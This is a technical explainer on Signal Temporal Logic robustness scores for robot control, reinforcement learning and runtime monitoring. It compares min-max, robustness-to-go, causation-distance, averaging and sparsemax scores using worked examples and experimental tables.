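The agent also needs memory. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, point out that a robot that must reach A and then B has to keep track of whether it has already been to A. The right action can differ between two visits to the same place.

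Their method gives the agent a memory and more frequent rewards. It first chooses a promising time for each goal, for example A at step 35 and B at step 120, with help from a learned estimate of future reward. This turns the formula into a sequence of subgoals. The agent's input includes the current time and flags that record its progress. At each step, the agent receives a reward based on its margin for the current subgoal. It also gets bonuses for completing subgoals, a penalty for breaking "avoid" constraints, and the min-max score at the end.

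Meng and colleagues removed parts of this design and measured how often the agent satisfied the formula. The figures are averages over ten tasks for a point moving in a plane, with seven training runs per task:

| Reward | Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only | time and flags | 11.7% |
| Final score and penalty | time and flags | 46.9% |
| Final score, penalty and progress bonus | time and flags | 49.8% |
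| Final score, penalty and margin at each step | time and flags | 84.6% |
| Everything | everything | 89.0% |
| Final score, penalty and margin at each step | time only | 47.5% |
| Final score, penalty and margin at each step | none | 11.4% |

An agent with memory that received only the final score did about as badly as one with frequent rewards but no memory. The largest improvement came from giving the agent the margin at each step. The min-max score is computed from the same kind of margin, but here the agent receives it immediately and for the goal it is currently pursuing.

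Despite the 11.7% result, a final score can work as a reward in some cases. Meng and colleagues also tested a recurrent network, which has its own memory, with the robustness score as its reward. It was a strong competitor on simpler formulas with runs of 50 or 100 steps, but its success rate dropped sharply as runs grew longer, up to 1,000 steps.

Two methods that optimize the score without reinforcement learning kept their performance on the longer runs. One tries many versions of the controller and keeps those with the best scores. The other, from *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (2023), trains a network by following the derivatives of an approximate score. So the trouble with long runs arises when an agent has to work out from a single number which of its many actions mattered, and can't come from the min-max score alone.

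These alternatives also had limits. The derivative-based method did well on a robot arm but failed completely on a simulated four-legged robot, probably because the simulator's derivatives were inaccurate. Meng and colleagues' full method succeeded 61.6% of the time on that robot and 86.5% of the time on a drone, while most competing methods stayed below 10% on both. But the full method doesn't handle formulas with "or", or requirements that something keep happening again and again. Its designers also had to choose the reward weights, such as 20 for each completed subgoal and 0.5 per unit of margin.

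### Learning minima and maxima directly

Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, keep the min-max score as the objective but change how the agent learns it. Most reinforcement learning estimates the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. For the task "stay safe until you reach the target", they replace the sum with this rule:

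value now = min(safety margin now, max(target margin now, best value at the next step))

Suppose a robot passes through three positions with safety margins of 4, 0.5 and 5, and target margins of −6, −3 and 1. It reaches the target at the third position, so the value there is min(5, 1) = 1. The value at the second position is min(0.5, max(−3, 1)) = 0.5, and the value at the first is min(4, max(−6, 0.5)) = 0.5. The small safety margin at the second position therefore determines the value at the first. The robot can learn these values one step at a time, without waiting for the end of the run.

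Tasks with several goals need more than one value. To visit A and B in either order, the robot must reach one at a point from which it can still reach the other safely. Calculating the best score for each part separately and taking the minimum isn't enough, because the best plan for one part may spoil another. Sharpless and colleagues therefore break the task into linked subtasks and train one network to estimate all their values. If the goals can come in any order, the number of values roughly doubles with each additional goal.

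In simulations, their method did better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the robustness score as its reward. The new method reliably handled tasks where a robot had to visit up to 128 targets in a fixed order. When teams of robots herded other robots or delivered packages, the researchers observed that the competing methods were too cautious. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) builds on this approach by making values depend on the history of the run, so the agent can tell when to switch from one part of the task to the next.

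Better learning doesn't change what the score rewards. Sharpless and colleagues warn that an agent may reach its target and then move far away to increase its safety margin. This is probably because only the safety requirement remains once the agent has reached the target, and the value of that requirement is higher farther from obstacles. The extra distance can't raise the score of the whole run above the smallest safety margin so far, but a policy that always chooses the next position with the highest value keeps moving the agent away.

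Engineers can adjust this behavior by rescaling a predicate. Multiplying the target margin by 10 leaves the verdict unchanged but makes the target less likely to determine the minimum. In most of their experiments, Sharpless and colleagues used predicates with only two values, one for true and one for false. An agent trained this way has no incentive to move away from its target, but it gains nothing from keeping more than the minimum distance from an obstacle.

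## What happens when the worst moment is already in the past?

Before the start, a planner can still change every part of the signal that its plan covers. A controller that uses model predictive control replans after each step, when part of the signal is already fixed. If the critical time lies in that part, no later action can change the critical margin.

For an "always" requirement, the score of the whole run is the smaller of the lowest margin so far and the lowest margin still to come, so it can't exceed the lowest margin so far. In the five-sample drive from the first section, the car reaches 97 km/h at second 2, so from then on the requirement to stay at or below 100 km/h can't score more than 3. The score is 3 whether the car spends the last two samples at 84 and 66 km/h or at 97 and 97.

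A single bad moment in the past can cap the score well below the best that the task allows, and the cap can only fall after that. Plans for the robot that had to visit two regions also tied before the start, but the score they shared was the best possible. Suppose a robot must stay in a square region whose center is 1 meter from every edge, and a gust of wind pushes it to within 0.2 meters of one edge. Every position at least 0.2 meters inside now gives the same score, so the controller may leave the robot where it is, especially if it also penalizes effort. A second gust that moves the robot 0.3 meters in the same direction then pushes it out. If the controller had first brought the robot back to the center, it would have had 0.7 meters to spare.

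A violation has a similar effect. If the first gust pushes the robot 0.5 meters outside the region, the score can't rise above −0.5. The robot could return at once or stay 0.5 meters outside until the end, and the score would be the same.

For "eventually", the best margin so far is a floor on the score instead of a cap. Once a robot has been 0.5 meters inside its goal, its score can't drop below 0.5, and another visit raises the score only if the robot gets further inside. A floor usually does less harm than a cap, because a positive floor means the robot has already satisfied the formula.

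### Scoring only what is still to come

When a specification joins several requirements with "and", a low past margin on one of them also hides how well the robot will meet the others. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a robot starts close to two obstacles and must later pass a person. The starting position caps the score at 0.1. The plan that maximizes the ordinary score passes within 0.13 meters of the person, and keeping a greater distance couldn't have raised the score.

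Their alternative is called robustness-to-go. It keeps the usual minima and maxima but changes the numbers that enter them each time the controller replans:

- A predicate at a past instant counts as plus infinity if it held and minus infinity if it failed.
- A predicate at a future instant counts as its usual margin in the planned signal.

With this score, the robot stays 0.79 meters away from the person. The past near miss with the obstacles now counts as plus infinity, so it can't be the minimum unless every other value is infinite too. The distance from the person therefore affects the score again. Output robustness, which Ferrère and colleagues proposed for falsification, uses infinities in the same way for predicates about inputs.

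In the five-sample drive, the first three margins of speed ≤ 100 become plus infinity after second 2. The continuation at 84 and 66 km/h then scores 16, the smaller of its two margins, and the continuation at 97 and 97 km/h scores 3. For the requirement to slow to 70 km/h at some point, the first three margins become minus infinity and drop out of the maximum, so the original continuation still scores 4.

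Replacing a past margin with an infinity of the same sign never changes whether the plan satisfies the formula, because minima and maxima preserve signs, but it does change what the score guarantees. A robustness-to-go of 16 means the verdict stays the same if every future margin shifts by less than 16, provided that the past verdicts are right. The ordinary score of 3 covers only shifts of less than 3, but it includes errors in the recorded past. Such errors can matter. If the car's speedometer read 4 km/h too low at second 2, the car had already broken the limit. The difference is usually acceptable for a controller, which can't change the past, but an engineer who evaluates the complete run afterwards still needs the ordinary score.

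Ilyes and colleagues also prove a link to formula progression, which rewrites a requirement after each step to cover only the rest of the run. For example, "stay at or below 100 km/h for four seconds" becomes "stay at or below 100 km/h for two seconds" after two seconds without a violation. "Reach the charger and always avoid the wall" becomes "always avoid the wall" once the robot has reached the charger. Robustness-to-go depends only on the future signal and this rewritten formula, so it can be computed without the earlier margins.

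Once an "always" requirement has failed, however, its robustness-to-go is minus infinity whatever the robot does next. The ordinary score at least drops further if a later violation is worse than the past one. An engineer who wants the robot to limit the damage would need to add a rule, such as restarting the requirement after each violation.

### How much it helped

Ilyes and colleagues used three scores as the objective of a model predictive controller and ran each version 50 times on two tasks:

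| Task | Ordinary score | Robustness-to-go | Average-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in a region | 80% | 96% | 98% |
| Reach a goal while avoiding a person | 68% | 74% | 72% |

In the first task, robustness-to-go succeeded in 48 runs and the ordinary score in 40. If the two were equally good and the runs independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The task also resembles the gust example, where returning to the center after an early excursion toward the edge doesn't improve the ordinary score. The average-based score did as well as robustness-to-go, although it sometimes took the robot close to walls.

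The second task is weaker evidence. Robustness-to-go differs from the ordinary score by three runs out of 50 and from the average-based score by one run. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Ilyes and colleagues also found that with robustness-to-go, the robot may leave a goal as soon as it reaches it. Before the robot arrives, the controller plans a path deep into the goal region, because the "eventually" part of the formula scores the best future margin. At the first step inside the region, the predicate holds, perhaps by only a centimeter. At the next replanning step, that past satisfaction counts as plus infinity, so the controller treats the goal as complete and drops the rest of the path.

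The ordinary score would still have rewarded the robot for going further in, as long as the margin at the goal limited the score. Robustness-to-go thus fixes one problem but lets the robot stop barely inside the goal, where a position error of two centimeters could mean that it never reached the goal at all. An engineer can prevent this by requiring the robot to stay inside the region for some time, such as five seconds. At the first step inside, most of those five seconds are still in the future, so their margins still count.

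### Monitors that run beside a system

A monitor is a program that checks a requirement while the system is still running. It has only part of the signal, so it can't calculate the final score. Deshmukh and colleagues' monitor instead calculates an interval from the lowest to the highest score that any continuation of the signal could produce. Each predicate contributes its margin at past instants and its range of possible margins at future ones. The monitor then applies the usual minima and maxima separately to the lower and upper ends of these ranges.

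For the five-sample drive, suppose that the car's speed is always between 0 and 200 km/h:

| Latest sample | Second 0 | Second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 | Second 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at or below 100 | −100 to 18 | −100 to 9 | −100 to 3 | −100 to 3 | 3 |
| Eventually at or below 70 | −12 to 70 | −12 to 70 | −12 to 70 | −12 to 70 | 4 |

If the upper end is below zero, the signal has violated the requirement and no continuation can change that. If the lower end is above zero, the signal has permanently satisfied the requirement. If zero lies between the two ends, the outcome is still undecided.

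The interval can only shrink or stay the same. Each new sample rules out some continuations and adds none, so the highest possible score can't rise and the lowest can't fall. That makes the interval suitable for stopping long simulations as soon as the result is certain, which is what Deshmukh and colleagues designed it for. Stopping early saved 10% to 20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments, and the monitoring added less than 1%.

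A car on the road doesn't stop at its first violation, and then the same property becomes a problem. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, a team that includes the three developers of the bandit method for falsification, describe a vehicle that must always stay below a speed of 10 for 100 time units:

| Time | What the vehicle does | Upper end of the interval |
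|---|---|---|
| 20 | exceeds the limit | falls below 0 |
| 30 | is at its fastest, 5 over the limit | −5 |
| 35 | is back below the limit | −5 |
| 40 to 45 | exceeds the limit again | −5 |

After time 30, a driver who relied on this monitor would learn nothing about the recovery or the second violation. The monitor's output would change again only if the vehicle went more than 5 over the limit.

Zhang and colleagues call the failure to follow such changes "evolution masking", and the special case in which the first violation hides later ones "violation masking". Both happen because the upper end of the interval can never exceed the lowest margin so far, which is the same cap that misleads a controller. Ilyes and colleagues therefore warn that using the interval as a controller's objective causes problems similar to those of the ordinary score.

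An earlier remedy was to reset the monitor when a violation ends, so that it discards the signal up to that point. In the example, a monitor with resets reports both violations. But its interval can still only shrink between resets, so it doesn't show that the first violation eases after time 30.

### Which instants cause the violation?

Zhang and colleagues instead check at each instant whether the signal's latest value is part of the cause of a violation. One of their two monitors marks the instant as a cause of violation, a cause of satisfaction, or irrelevant. The other calculates a violation causation distance, which is negative if the latest value contributes to a violation and otherwise measures how far the value is from doing so. There is a matching distance for satisfaction.

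For a plain "always" requirement, the violation causation distance is the current margin. In the example with the speed limit of 10, it rises after time 30, becomes positive at 35 and turns negative again at 40. An engineer could get the same information by subtracting the speed from 10, so the method is more useful for requirements that concern several instants together.

For example, suppose a car may exceed a speed of 10 only briefly, so its speed must be below 10 at least once in any three consecutive samples. For a drive sampled every second from 0 to 8, the STL formula is G[0,6] F[0,2](speed < 10).

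| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Upper end of the interval | | | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Violation causation distance | | | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

For this formula, the causation distance is the highest margin among the latest three samples. It turns negative at second 3, after three consecutive samples above 10, and rises to 1 at second 4, when the car slows to 9. The car is too fast again at seconds 5 and 6, but the distance stays at 1 because the sample from second 4 is still among the latest three. The second violation, at second 7, is milder than the first, so only the causation distance shows it.

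The causation distances are enough to reconstruct the interval. Zhang and colleagues prove that the interval's upper end is always the lowest violation causation distance so far, as the table illustrates, and that its lower end is the highest satisfaction causation distance so far. A program that needs a final verdict can therefore still get one from the causation distances.

The monitors were compared on a simulated fuel controller whose air-to-fuel ratio must stay within 0.1 of a reference value. In one run, the interval revealed only the first violation, just after time 15. The system recovered at about time 17 and then violated the requirement four more times. The monitor with resets detected every violation but gave a nearly constant value during each one. The causation distance detected them all and also tracked their severity.

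Calculating the distances can be slow if the formula has nested temporal operators, because each margin belongs to many overlapping time windows. *CauMon* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster program that stores the results for each part of the formula and updates the minimum of a moving window without comparing all its values again. One test used the requirement that whenever a car's speed exceeds 50, its engine speed must drop below 3,000 rpm between one and three seconds later. For each signal, a program that followed the definition directly took about 2,000 seconds, CauMon took about 2.2 seconds, and the interval monitor took about 1.6. On a requirement with three levels of nesting, the direct program didn't finish within 5,000 seconds, while CauMon took about 1.9.

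Causation distances remove masking by the past, but not masking between predicates. The violation causation distance of an "and" formula is the smaller of the distances for its two parts, so a large engine-speed violation still hides a small violation of the car's speed limit.

### Rewarding recovery

A reinforcement learning agent has the same problem as a driver whose monitor is stuck at −5. If each step's reward is the score of the run so far, one bad moment can keep all later rewards low, even for actions that bring the system back within its limits. *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the violation causation distance, smoothed with log-sum-exp, as the reward.

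They tested it on four simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. Hopper and Walker are a one-legged and a two-legged robot that must stay upright and keep moving forward, and in Reach-Avoid the agent steers a point to a goal past nine hazards. Each requirement combines limits that must always hold with a condition that must come true again and again within a set number of steps. The table gives the average share of test runs that satisfied the whole requirement:

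| Reward | Cart-Pole | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed causation distance | 43% | 83% | 71% |
| Ordinary min-max score | training failed | 62% | training failed |
| Min-max score with log-sum-exp smoothing | training failed | 78% | training failed |
| Min-max score with another smoothing method | training failed | 67% | 36% |
| Reward designed by hand | 10% | 35% | 21% |

No method satisfied the whole requirement in Reach-Avoid, because the point started too far from the goal to reach it within the required 40 steps. The causation reward satisfied the safety part in 42% of runs, compared with 23% for the ordinary score and 45% for the hand-designed reward.

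These results are consistent with the idea that masking by the past harms training, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The agent with the causation reward also received a short history of states as input, whereas Tang and colleagues describe earlier STL-based methods as giving the network only a single state. Some of the improvement may therefore come from memory, which also made a large difference in Meng and colleagues' experiments. But more memory didn't always help. When Tang and colleagues lengthened the history in Cart-Pole from 11 states to 31, the share of fully successful runs fell from 43% to 15%.

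## Do scores that count every instant remove the problem?

Robustness-to-go and the causation distances change which instants enter the minima and maxima, but one instant still determines each result. Average-based scores replace the minima and maxima, so many instants contribute. This removes much of the masking but creates a new kind, in which many good instants hide a bad one.

### The arithmetic-geometric mean

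Mehdipour and colleagues first scale every signal to lie between −1 and 1. They then halve each distance from a threshold, so that the margins lie between −1 and 1 as well. For margins m₁ to m_N at the N instants of a time window, the rules are:

| | If satisfied | If violated |
|---|---|---|
| Always | ((1 + m₁) × … × (1 + m_N))^(1/N) − 1 | sum of the negative margins, divided by N |
| Eventually | sum of the positive margins, divided by N | 1 − ((1 − m₁) × … × (1 − m_N))^(1/N) |

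"And" works like "always", and "or" works like "eventually", with the parts of the formula in place of the instants.

A plain average of all the margins would sometimes give the wrong verdict. Nine margins of 0.5 and one of −0.5 average 0.4, although the signal violates the "always" requirement. The averaging rule therefore depends on the verdict, so that the average can't reverse it. If "always" fails, the instants that hold count as zero, so they can't cancel the violation. If "eventually" succeeds, the instants that fail count as zero, because the formula doesn't require them to hold.

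In the other two cases, all the margins have the same sign, and the rules use a geometric mean, which is sensitive to how evenly the margins are spread. For a satisfied "always", margins of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.5, while 0.2 and 0.8 score 0.47. The lower score for the uneven pair suits a requirement that depends on its weakest instant. For a violated "eventually", margins of −0.5 and −0.5 score −0.5, while −0.2 and −0.8 score −0.47. The uneven pair scores slightly higher because one of its instants is close to success, and "eventually" requires only one success.

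The arithmetic-geometric score removes some of the masking between predicates. In the robot example, position must exceed 5 out of 10 and battery must exceed 30 out of 100. At position 6, the normalized min-max score is 0.1 for every battery level from 40 to 100. The arithmetic-geometric score rises with every increase in battery level, from 0.05 at 31 to 0.37 at 100.

The score also rewards longer visits, as it did in the noise test. Mehdipour and colleagues interpret the "eventually" rule as requiring the robot to satisfy the condition as early and for as long as possible, but the formula supports only the "as long as possible" part. An average doesn't depend on the order of the samples, so a one-step visit just before the deadline scores the same as an equally deep one at the start. Arriving early raises the score only if the robot uses the extra time to stay longer.

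Some masking also remains by design. When one part of an "and" fails, every part that holds counts as zero. If a car is slightly over its speed limit, its distance from a wall can shrink from 5 meters to 5 centimeters without changing the score.

### Good instants can hide a near miss

The trouble with averaging shows up when one margin is much smaller than the rest. The table compares four signals on an "always" requirement over ten instants:

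| Margins | Min-max score | Arithmetic-geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| nine of 0.9 and one of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| ten of 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| one of −0.5, the rest positive | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| ten of −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The min-max score ranks the steady signal far above the one with a near miss, and the arithmetic-geometric score reverses the order. The arithmetic-geometric score also gives a single large violation a better score than ten small ones. An engineer may want this for a thermostat, because ten slightly cold hours can be worse than one very cold hour, but for a robot near a person, one deep intrusion is usually worse than ten slight ones.

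Mehdipour and colleagues write that a positive score gives a margin within which no perturbation changes the verdict. This is true for a plain "eventually" requirement, because an average of the positive margins can't exceed the largest one, but it is false for "always". The first signal in the table scores 0.78, but a disturbance of 0.02 at one instant makes it violate the requirement.

The same thing happens between predicates. A robot at position 5.01 with a full battery is barely past its position limit but scores 0.30. A robot at position 7 with its battery at 50 has a comfortable margin on both predicates but scores 0.20. With the same normalization, the min-max scores are 0.001 and 0.2.

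When an "always" is satisfied, the derivative of the score with respect to an instant's margin m is proportional to 1/(1 + m). For the signal with the near miss, the derivative at the instant with a margin of 0.01 is therefore only 1.9 times the derivative at an instant with a margin of 0.9. An optimizer can raise the score by slightly reducing the margin at the near miss if this increases the margins at two already safe instants by the same amount each.

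This trade keeps raising the score right up to the point of violation. As the smallest margin shrinks to zero, the score approaches 0.78, and when the margin becomes slightly negative, the score drops to just below zero. The drop is a strong reason not to cross the limit, but the derivative does not indicate that the limit is near.

Ilyes and colleagues observed the effect in their experiments with replanning. In the task where a robot must reach a goal and avoid a person, it starts between two walls. In a run where the person stood still, the average-based controller steered much closer to the walls than the others did. Ilyes and colleagues explain that the critical point doesn't dominate this score, so the robot can score well despite almost colliding. The averages over the successful runs with a moving person fit this explanation:

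| Score the controller maximizes | Resulting min-max score | Resulting arithmetic-geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary min-max | 0.077 | 0.162 |
| Robustness-to-go | 0.069 | 0.163 |
| Arithmetic-geometric | 0.046 | 0.208 |

The average-based controller also kept farther from the person, averaging 0.40 meters compared with 0.27 for robustness-to-go, although the distances varied a lot between runs. It seems to have traded clearance at the walls for clearance elsewhere, and its success rate was about the same.

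In the other task, the robot only had to stay inside a circular region, with no second requirement to trade off against this one. The average-based controller achieved an average min-max score of 0.37, compared with 0.24 for the controller that maximized the min-max score itself. The second controller's early approach to the edge limited its score. So averaging can improve even the worst margin when the best way to raise the average is also the safest.

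### An exponent between averaging and the minimum

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2024), in *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic*, turn the choice of mean into a setting. They present the result as a solution to both masking and locality, with parameters that determine how conservative the score is. Damera and colleagues give the rule for an "and" with d parts in *SparseMax-∂STL*:

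- If every margin is positive, the score is ((m₁^p + … + m_d^p)/d)^(1/p), or the geometric mean if p = 0.
- Otherwise, the score is −((v₁^q + … + v_d^q)/d)^(1/q), where v is the size of the violation, or zero for a part that holds.

With p = 1 and q = 1, both rules are ordinary averages. As p falls toward minus infinity and q rises toward infinity, the score approaches the min-max score. The next table shows the scores under several settings for a signal whose margin is 0.01 at one instant and 0.9 at all others. A steady signal with a margin of 0.4 scores 0.40 under each of these settings.

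| Score | 10 instants | 1,000 instants |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-geometric | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Generalized mean, p = 0 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Generalized mean, p = −1 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Generalized mean, p = −10 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Min-max | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With p = −1, the steady signal ranks first over ten instants but not over 1,000, because the near miss is then only one instant in a thousand. The same happens with violations. With q = 2, a single violation of 0.5 scores −0.16 over ten instants, which is worse than a steady violation of 0.06, but −0.016 over 1,000 instants, which is better. An engineer who tunes the exponents on short runs or at a low sampling rate may therefore find that the ranking reverses on longer runs or at a higher rate.

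Uzun and colleagues designed a smooth variant for gradient methods. It squares the margins, averages them and takes the square root, with a tiny constant added to remove the kinks at zero. The sign of the score still correctly indicates whether the signal satisfies the formula. The lowest value of their exponent, also written p, is 1. At that value, a violated "and" scores minus the root mean square of its violations. As p rises, the score approaches the worst violation.

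However, the exponent p affects only a violated "and" or a satisfied "or". A satisfied "and" always gets a geometric mean, so the signal with one near miss in ten scores 0.57 whatever the value of p. Raising p therefore can't remove the compensation when a plan barely passes, which is the case that matters most for safety.

The derivatives still favor the near miss. Uzun and colleagues don't add 1 to the margins, so each instant's weight in the derivative is proportional to 1/m instead of 1/(1 + m). This gives the near miss 90 times the weight of each comfortable instant, or 91% of the total. An optimizer that starts from this signal will mostly raise the near miss, even though the score already rates the signal above the steady one.

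Uzun and colleagues also show a search that fails because of locality. A vehicle travels from (0, 0) to (8, 0) along a path of nine points, with at most 1.5 between neighboring points, and at least one point must lie inside a circle. On the initial path, the second point is closest to the circle's center, so a search using a smoothed min-max score with a sharpness of 25 moves almost only that point. But the second point must stay within 1.5 of the start, which is too far from the circle, and the search ends without meeting the requirement. With their own score, the search still moves the second point most, but it also moves the others, some of which can reach the circle.

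This argument for averaging is strong while a requirement still fails, because the optimizer needs information about alternatives and there is no safety margin to lose yet. It is weaker once the requirement holds, because the smallest margin then determines how much disturbance the plan can tolerate.

### Should improving any part raise the score?

In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas call masking in an "and" the shadowing problem. To give a learning program credit for partial progress, they ask for a property called shadow-lifting, which means that when all parts of an "and" have the same nonzero margin, raising any one margin must raise the score.

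The arithmetic-geometric score has shadow-lifting, unlike the min-max score. A score with shadow-lifting can't be associative, so grouping the parts of an "and" differently can change the result. It also can't be smooth everywhere if it gives the correct verdict and, when all the margins are equal, returns their shared value.

Varnai and Dimarogonas propose a new score that has shadow-lifting without the large compensation. For a satisfied "and", it is a weighted average in which a part with margin m gets a weight of e^(−ν(m − m_min)/m_min), where m_min is the smallest margin and ν is a setting. The weights depend on ratios between margins, so a change of units that scales every margin equally doesn't affect them. With ν = 3, which they use in their experiments, the signal with nine margins of 0.9 and one of 0.01 scores 0.01, as it does with the min-max score, because the other margins are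 90 times larger and get practically no weight.

But shadow-lifting covers only small improvements from a tie. With two parts, one of which stays at 1, the score changes like this:

| Margin of the other part | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with ν = 3 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Raising the second margin from 1.4 to 2 lowers the score. Another formula would have the same problem unless it gave up one of the authors' other conditions, which require the score to lie between the smallest and largest margins, to scale with the margins, and to have a continuous slope wherever a single margin is the smallest. The authors prove that such a score must return to the smallest margin as all the others grow without limit. Shadow-lifting makes the score rise above that margin first, so it has to fall again later.

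They tested three scores on a simulated robot that had to visit two nearby regions repeatedly, at least once every four seconds. The search could settle on either of two visiting schedules, but one required the robot to travel faster than its motors allow. Some runs also had a feedback controller that guided the robot toward the regions. The table gives the share of 25 runs that found a feasible plan:

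| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New score, ν = 3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among successful runs, those using the new score met the requirement 20% to 25% sooner than those using the min-max score. Without guidance, 60% of runs with the new score succeeded, compared with 84% with the min-max score, though chance could explain this difference because there were only 25 runs of each.

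The poor results of the arithmetic-geometric score are unlikely to be due to chance. Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest two causes. The score may reward partial improvements so heavily that the search settles on the impossible schedule, and the learning method may work poorly with the score's jump at the boundary between violation and satisfaction. Either way, counting every part didn't by itself make learning easier. The evidence comes from one small task, and Varnai and Dimarogonas call for tests on a wider range.

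### Keeping the weight on a few instants

The min-max score is easiest to defend when a single failure is unacceptable. According to Damera and colleagues, *Generalized Mean Robustness* concedes that a measure based only on the most critical time suits control in safety-critical applications. Calin Belta, who co-authored the average-based scores, also co-authored a newer score that puts most of the weight back on the worst instants.

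This score, sparsemax robustness, replaces each minimum with a calculation that has one setting, γ:

1. Find the threshold for which the distances of the margins below it add up to γ.
2. Give each margin below the threshold a weight equal to its distance from the threshold divided by γ. All other margins get a weight of exactly zero.
3. Take the weighted average of the margins and subtract γ/2 × (1 − the sum of the squared weights).

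For example, suppose γ is 0.2 and the margins are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.90. The threshold is 0.225, because the first two margins fall below it by 0.125 and 0.075, which add up to γ. The weights are 62.5%, 37.5% and zero, so the weighted average is 0.119. After the subtraction, the score is 0.072, below the true minimum of 0.10.

Maxima are similar, but put the weight on the highest values. Damera and colleagues prove that each approximate minimum or maximum is never above the exact value and at most γ/2 below it, however many instants there are. The score of the whole formula is therefore a lower bound on the min-max score, so a sparsemax score of 0.2 guarantees a real margin of at least 0.2.

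With γ = 0.2, the signal with one near miss in ten scores 0.01 and the steady signal scores 0.31, so good instants can't compensate for a bad one. The score still rises somewhat when the condition holds for longer. For the requirement F[1,4](S > 0.5), a signal that reaches a margin of 0.5 at all four samples scores 0.5, and one that reaches it at only one sample and fails at the rest scores 0.425. The arithmetic-geometric score separates these two signals much more, at 0.5 and 0.125.

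The difference between a lower bound and a score that only has the right sign matters when an engineer uses it as a constraint. Damera and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that must stay out of a forbidden disk until it reaches another region, among other requirements. They asked an optimizer for the path with the least effort whose score was at least 0.2 meters. The middle column gives the score of a separate, fixed path whose real margin is 0.3 meters:

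| Score in the constraint | Score of a path with a margin of 0.3 m | Real margin of the path found |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized mean, p = 0 and q = 1 | 1.69 | less than 0.001 m |
| Generalized mean, p = −10 and q = 10 | 0.49 | 0.141 m |
| Log-sum-exp, shifted to be a lower bound | 0.258 | 0.218 m |
| Sparsemax | 0.214 | 0.248 m |

With the geometric mean, the request for 20 centimeters produced a path that was less than a millimeter from violating the requirement. Large margins elsewhere compensated for the small one. The comparison puts the generalized mean at a disadvantage, because its developers maximize it instead of only requiring a minimum value. But the comparison shows that an average-based score can also reward barely satisfying behavior, and in this case the score did so more than the lower bounds did.

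Averaging and smoothing can also dilute a violation over a long run. In a second simulation, a robot arm entered a zone reserved for a person and then waited just outside it. The arm spent only 18 or 19 samples inside the zone and hundreds or thousands waiting. When the run grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the violation stayed the same, but the shifted log-sum-exp score's weight on the samples inside the zone fell from 22% to 4% of the total. With sparsemax, all the weight stayed on those samples.

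An optimizer that used sparsemax found a satisfying motion after a median of one or two updates at every length tested. With the shifted log-sum-exp score, the median ranged from 4.5 to 19.5 updates and was higher for longer runs. The generalized mean with exponents of −10 and 10 was as fast as sparsemax, but after 100 updates on the 40-second runs, its median min-max score was only about 0.01, compared with 0.17 for sparsemax.

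Exact zeros bring back some of the original masking. An instant just above the threshold does not affect the derivative, so the optimizer cannot detect that it is about to become critical. In a nested formula, a zero at an inner operator also hides that instant from all the operators outside it. The score also underestimates the true margin, so it can reject a plan that works. In 3 of 32 runs at 40 seconds, the longest horizon tested for optimization, the search never met its own sparsemax constraint.

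The zeros also save computation. In the follow-up paper *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) plan the motions of two robot arms that share a hand-off zone. The zone is made up of cells, and whenever one arm is due to visit a cell, the other must stay out until the first has left.

The solver uses second derivatives, which describe how pairs of variables jointly affect the score. With log-sum-exp, it may have to consider every pair of variables within a formula's time windows, while sparsemax limits it to pairs connected to instants with nonzero weight. For a plan of 400 time steps, sparsemax reduced the number of matrix products needed for the second derivatives from 1,204 to 63.

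Sparsemax was up to 27 times faster than the shifted log-sum-exp score in CasADi and IPOPT, two standard tools for calculating derivatives and solving such problems. In one comparison, with 200 time steps and starting from the previous plan, both methods needed three updates. Sparsemax took 0.22 seconds and log-sum-exp took 18 times as long, so the gain came from faster updates rather than a better search direction.

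Switching to sparsemax in existing software wouldn't by itself produce this gain. Tools such as CasADi find zeros from the program's structure, which is the same for both scores, whereas the zeros of sparsemax depend on the current plan. Damera and colleagues identify which instants have nonzero weight, calculate only the derivatives needed for those instants, and check at the next update whether the same instants still apply. With this method, a controller that replanned every 0.5 seconds over a horizon of 2 seconds finished each calculation within 0.40 seconds, even after one of the arms was delayed.

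## Which intentions behind a requirement does the score leave out?

Averages, generalized means and sparsemax divide the weight among instants in different ways. The right choice for a requirement depends on what the people who wrote it wanted from the system, and a formula often states only part of that. In each made-up case below, most people would prefer one of the two behaviors, but its min-max score is no higher than the other's.

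| What people want | Requirement | Better behavior and its score | Worse behavior and its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition that lasts | A sterilizer must reach 121 °C within an hour | 124 °C for 20 minutes: 3 | 124 °C for 10 seconds: 3 |
| Few violations | Street noise must stay at or below 60 decibels all night | one truck at 70: −10 | forty trucks at 70: −10 |
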